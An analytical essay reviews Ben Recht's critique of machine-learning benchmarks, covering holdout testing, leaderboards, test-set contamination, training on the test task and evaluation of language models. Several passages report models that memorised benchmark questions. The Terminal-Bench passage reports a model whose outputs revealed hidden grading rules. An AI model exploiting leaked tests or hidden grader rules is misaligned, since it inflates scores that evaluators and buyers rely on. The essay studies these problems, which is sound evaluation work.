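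The process looks like an optimization algorithm spread over thousands of people. Orr and Kang describe it as hill-climbing, which means trying small changes and keeping those that raise the score. Shared code lets each group start from the best method so far, and a public leaderboard shows which one that is. In theory, this behaviour can cause adaptive overfitting to the test set, so Recht's account of progress depends on the evidence that it causes little in practice.

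Recht argues, however, that an evaluation that has to look fair to everyone becomes a number, then an average over many cases, and finally a target to optimize. Anything the number leaves out is then ignored. Netflix never used the system that won its prize, which combined 104 algorithms, because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. The company had also begun streaming films by then, and what people watched mattered more than how many stars they gave.

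Sharing data can also be risky. Netflix had replaced its customers' names with numbers, but two researchers identified some customers by matching their ratings with public reviews on another website. After lawsuits and a government inquiry, Netflix cancelled its plans for a second contest.

### What a failed competition proves

Competitions are much better at showing that something can be predicted than that it can't. One good entry is enough to show that prediction is possible on the data at hand, but even after a thousand bad entries, the next contestant may succeed by using a different method or preparing the data differently. In *Benchmarking Culture*, Recht calls "Y is not predictable from X" an invalid kind of AI paper, and imagines a high-school student replying "skill issue" after changing the rules slightly and getting it to work.

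Recht discussed a harder case in a July 2025 blog post. In the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers used a large body of data, collected on children and their families over many years, to predict outcomes such as school grades, eviction and material hardship. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple baseline model. The outcomes may be unpredictable, but Recht points out that too much of the data may have been missing, or that a measure such as "grit" may not capture anything stable enough to predict. He says he has no good answer to what would count as convincing evidence of unpredictability.

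Recht thinks mathematical proofs don't avoid the problem, because they hold only under their assumptions. For example, a simple linear classifier cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Adding a second layer, or supplying the right combination of the inputs as an extra feature, removes this limitation.

Recht is right about the logic, but a failed competition can still be useful evidence. If hundreds of capable people can barely beat a simple model, a housing agency has good reason not to buy an eviction predictor built on similar data, even without proof that no such predictor could work.

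### Choosing the task, and using the score

The task stays fixed in both the Kaggle records and the image replications. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) changed the selection of tasks and found that this alone could significantly change how methods compared. For example, if model A scores 90 and 70 on two tasks and model B scores 84 and 78, B has the higher average, but A wins if the second task is left out. All four scores could be accurate, so a vault or a fresh test set would make no difference.

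Something like this may have happened to neural networks. Support vector machines, a rival method, were competitive with them on the digit-recognition benchmarks of the 1990s, and *Datasets* gives this as one reason interest in neural networks faded. If Recht is right that one benchmark led the field to adopt neural networks, earlier benchmarks may have helped delay their adoption.

In support of Recht's view, *Datasets* cites later work in which the relative performance of models stayed stable across many kinds of distribution shift. But a model's success on new photographs of the same objects does not show that it is better at another task. Jessica Hullman, in a comment reproduced in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024), accepts that frictionless reproducibility has driven progress, but finds it hard to tell how much of the apparent success comes from fitting models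 to the standard benchmarks.

Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford thinks the two sides are often arguing about different uses of a score. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo (2026) distinguishes benchmarks that developers use to choose a direction from benchmarks used to certify that a system has reached a required level. His main example is the ImageNet replication, where the models' ranking held up while their scores fell. He adds that contamination can distort the ranking too, as can training some models more heavily than others for the tested task.

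This fits Recht's distinction between internal and external validity quite well, but it shows more clearly who suffers from a mistake. A developer who follows a misleading ranking mostly wastes their own time and computing power. Someone who approves an unready system because of its score leaves its users to deal with the consequences. *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate* (2020) likewise finds that the common task framework provides no foundation for deploying an algorithm in the real world. A company can run a small pilot before it commits to a system, but a regulator often has to decide without one. Once a rule requires a particular score, developers have a strong reason to optimize for it.

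## Recht on evaluating language models

Recht doubts that leaderboards like those of ImageNet and the Kaggle contests can adequately evaluate large language models. Those competitions gave every competitor the same task and, for the most part, the same training data. A large language model is trained on much of the internet to continue text, and its makers sell it as a tool for almost anything.

### From datasets to exams

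In *Benchmarking Culture*, which summarises a talk he gave in March 2026, Recht defines evaluation as measuring the difference between what people say they expect of a system and how it performs. He and Deborah Raji, who taught a course with him in 2025, adapted the definition from one Peter Rossi devised for judging social programmes. The expectation was easy to state for ImageNet, where a system had to pick the right one of 1,000 labels for each photograph, but it is much harder to state for a chatbot.

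Recht traces the change through OpenAI's GPT models. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a general-purpose predictor but supported the claim with results on fairly standard datasets and metrics. The tests for GPT-3 were harder to define, though they still produced tables of scores. For GPT-4, OpenAI issued what Recht calls a press release formatted like a paper, and bragged about the model's answers on standardised tests. He grants that the results were very impressive and that GPT-4 surpassed people's expectations. But employers value a high exam mark because people who can pass the exam can usually do related work, and showing that the same is true of a language model requires separate evidence.

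Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) had objected to general-purpose benchmarks before chatbots became popular. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* compares these benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to show everything in the world. After rooms for carrots and for things you find on a wall, the visitor opens a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and her co-authors think a finite set of tasks can no more represent "language understanding" than the museum can contain everything, and that researchers using the common task framework drifted into claiming otherwise. They don't deny that the benchmarks are useful for narrower purposes.

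Developers have also stopped agreeing on which benchmarks to use. In 2025, 11 developers highlighted 231 benchmarks across 139 model releases, and 63.2 percent of those benchmarks were each used by only one developer. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that these benchmarks serve market positioning more than measurement. A benchmark that only one company reports can't do what ImageNet did, because there are no competitors' scores to compare.

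Recht uses Meta as a cautionary example. By his account, the company "nuked" its AI division after a model did badly on GPT-4-style evaluation, users disliked the model, and the company was caught cheating on its evaluations. It then spent $14 billion on new AI talent.

The documented part is narrower than Recht's claim. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants there before releasing Llama 4. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the researchers on how the study began. They had submitted their own model, noticed that the site seemed to show it less often than proprietary models, and asked the organisers why. In the discussions that followed, they learned that a few providers were testing several variants in private.

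Private testing matters because the best of several scores tends to be partly luck. If 27 variants were equally good and each collected its own votes, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average. This effect is small on ImageNet because similar models get lucky on the same pictures, but variants judged on separate votes don't share their luck in this way. The organisers knew about the private testing, so it supports a charge of unequal access better than a charge of cheating.

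Recht concludes that people will judge generative AI "with our wallets", and adds, "No leaderboard will help us do that." He says coders' experiences and "managers' fever dreams" already decide how people rate coding agents. Nathan Lambert gives a consistent example in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture for his course on training language models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, and their tiny differences on the main benchmarks did not show which one to use. People found the differences that mattered, such as behaviour over long tasks, by working with the models.

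### Test questions in the training data

Language models also pose a more basic problem for the holdout method, whose guarantee requires test examples that the model has never seen. Test-set reuse weakens that condition gradually, with each published score, but contamination can violate it before anyone has scored the model. Arora and Zhang's sleeping referee argument doesn't solve this problem either, because a web crawl made after the benchmark's release may contain the answers.

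The closest parallel to ImageNetV2 is GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K, the benchmark of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, name the ImageNet study as a major inspiration. They had people write 2,108 new problems without help from language models and asked for the same mix of solution lengths as in GSM8K. After they checked the answers and matched the two sets on answer size, 1,205 problems remained.

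They compared the difficulty of the old and new problems more thoroughly than Recht's team had been able to. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets. So the new problems were no harder, and a lower score on them is a fairly clear sign of contamination or of tuning to GSM8K.

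Some models lost up to 8 points. For a model that gets 70 percent right, the standard error on the new set is about 1.3 points, so the largest drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test questions also tended to drop more (r² = 0.36), which suggests that some had partly memorised the questions.

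This differs from ImageNetV2, where every model's accuracy fell. But even the overfitted models could do arithmetic. Phi-2's accuracy dropped by 6 points, and it still solved over half of the new problems. Zhang and his co-authors suspect that strong models generalise even when they have seen the test questions. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and they think it unlikely that the company kept the test data out of only that model's training. Their argument is reasonable but weak, since it rests on a single model.

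Later studies have tested whether contamination changes models' rankings as well as their scores. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks, including GSM8K. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With newly written questions, the correlation was 0.972. If these are Spearman correlations, models typically moved about one place with the reworded questions and three with the new ones.

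The method can detect models that were trained on test questions. Xiao and Cheng also had results for models that other researchers had deliberately trained this way, and two of these fell 17 and 10 places on GSM8K when the scoring switched to reworded questions. The main weakness is the age of the 47 models, which come from the time of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5.

Tests with newer material give mixed results. *VeRA* (2026) reports results for 16 models on fresh versions of the problems in four benchmarks. The average score barely changed on two of them (up 0.35 points and down 1.04), but the models showed familiarity with specific problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. *MMBench-Live* (2026) found that the overall ranking of models that handle both images and text stayed largely the same on an updated test, though rankings on individual skills agreed less closely.

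The most serious counterexample is from November 2026. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models, which have had only their initial training on text, by giving them a few solved examples and a test question and letting them keep writing. After answering, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions and answers from the same test set, although none of these were in its input. It reproduced 96 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, including a typo in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 percent.

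The researchers then marked every answer to a leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last of the four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

That reversal is uncertain, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. If ERNIE could have earned about 69 percent of its lost marks without the leak, it would still match the next-best model's full score of 80.0. This is plausible, since its rivals average around 80. The experiment proves that the test questions leaked and that ERNIE's first place can't be trusted, but it doesn't establish the true ranking.

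Contamination can also involve a benchmark's grading rules. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line agents, asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. When it was solving tasks normally, its output mentioned apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. A fresh set of tasks with new rules would expose this contamination, as ImageNetV2 would have exposed models that had memorised photographs.

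### Practising for the test

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still prepare a model for that type of question. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) place this practice somewhere between fair preparation and an unfair advantage, and regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable. It can still mislead anyone who wants to know which model has the better underlying ability.

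They collected 56 base models and fitted accuracy A to the computing power C used in training:

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here r is the accuracy of guessing, c is the point where a model starts to beat guessing, α is the gain from further computing power, and ε is noise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. That advantage was 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

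Next they trained every model further on the same relevant tasks, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both tests, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Two further experiments suggest that leaked questions are unlikely to explain the newer models' advantage. In the first, the researchers recreated the advantage by giving only some of the older models the extra training (9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K). The second used two benchmarks that score a model by which answer it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no clear advantage on these until the researchers presented the same questions in multiple-choice form. Memorised answers should have helped in either format, so the newer models had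 probably become better at multiple choice.

The same remedy makes rankings agree more across benchmarks. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, before and after giving every model the same training for each benchmark. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks on average put about 76 percent of model pairs in the same order before the training and 88 percent after it.

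This is the best evidence that something like the stable rankings of the ImageNet years survives in language models, but none of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The method also ranks models by how well they could perform after further training, while most people use a model as it comes. The adjusted ranking, which LM-Harmony publishes as a leaderboard, would help a company choosing a model to adapt to its own data, but a lawyer choosing a chatbot would want the unadjusted scores. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that needs no separate training data, but it still requires changing the model, which outsiders can't freely do to a closed one.

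### Error bars or open code

Some researchers think evaluation would improve if people reported uncertainty properly. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller recommends publishing a standard error with every score and comparing two models question by question. Suppose both models get about 80 percent of 1,000 questions right. If their results were uncorrelated, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 1.8 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall to 1.3 points without any additional questions.

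Bowyer and colleagues (2025) warn that the usual formula for the standard error fails on small benchmarks. If a model answers all 30 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's true accuracy were certain to be 100 percent. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely gives a 95 percent interval from about 89 percent to just under 100.

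Jessica Hullman has the broader concern that researchers' claims should match their evidence. She argued that people who dismiss statistical requirements without offering an alternative seem to be saying that everything is fine.

Recht replied in July 2025 that his alternative is open models, open data and open code. Readers who doubt a result can then run the code, which he thinks makes 90 pages of robustness checks unnecessary. He argues that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors, and that the field would have built nothing if it had followed the guidelines of classical statistics. Openness is the one norm he wants to strengthen. The statistician Andrew Gelman called this a reasonable, anti-bureaucratic engineering view. Gelman finds it valuable to register an analysis plan before seeing the data but would not want to require it, and Recht strongly agreed.

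Recht has a good case about the size of the errors. Practice on the test task accounted for 19 points on GSM8K, and contamination or tuning for up to 8, while the sampling error was between one and two points. Error bars would not have revealed either problem. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed the effect of practice with a regression, standard errors that allow for related models, and significance tests, which Recht says reveal nothing interesting about machine learning. Error bars are also easy to compute, and they would help when two leading models are nearly tied.

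Recht's remedy is hard to apply to the models most people use. A conference can refuse a paper that comes without code, but OpenAI announced GPT-4 without going through a conference, and he concedes that companies may stop publishing altogether. He regards experiments on closed models as research on how people interact with proprietary software. That may be right as a view of science, but it gives little guidance to a hospital considering such a model.

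Partial openness already helps. The researchers who found that ERNIE reproduced test questions had access to the model but not to its training data. For closed models, outsiders can write new questions and keep them private, as the makers of GSM1k did. They still had to send the questions to the companies' servers to get answers, so they held a few back in case the rest leaked. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) points to homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, as a way to score a model on a hidden test set. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) agree with Recht that traditional benchmarks are not good enough for generative AI, but they want more organised competition, whereas he expects the market to decide.

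### Can a leaderboard measure paid work?

Moritz Hardt shares much of Recht's history and some of his doubts about benchmarks. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) accepts that benchmarks encourage gaming and often transfer poorly to the real world. Quanta Magazine sums up his position as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". He and Recht disagree about theory. Recht thinks statistical theory has mostly trailed behind practice and produced bad advice for practitioners, whereas Hardt thinks the field managed without a theory of benchmarks mostly by luck and now needs one.

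In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls model rankings, rather than scores, the main scientific product of benchmarks. He proposes giving models equal preparation to address unknown training data, but two other problems are harder. One is that a single ranking based on many tasks is fragile. Suppose model A beats B on one task and B beats A on another, so their average ranks are equal. If a weaker model C then places between them on the first task and last on the second, A moves ahead of B, with an average rank of 1.5 to B's 2, although neither model has changed.

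The other problem is finding anyone who can mark the answers once models are better than the people testing them. Developers can use one model to judge another, but model judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Hardt reports that when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

The Remote Labor Index tests Recht's claim about wallets more directly. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to see whether AI agents could complete freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects where the agent's work is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

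A gap of 20 points on work that people have paid for is useful to a buyer, so "no leaderboard" is too strong. The market is also not an independent test of models, because buyers' choices can depend on benchmark scores. Hardt notes that chief executives recite their scores to shareholders, and buyers read the same announcements.

The index measures the quality of the finished work, but clients also care about price, delays and the effort of checking. At a 41 percent success rate, a client who can't tell good work from bad at a glance has to inspect every project and redo or reject more than half of them. Whether that is cheaper than hiring a freelancer depends on the job, and the client may not find out until after paying.
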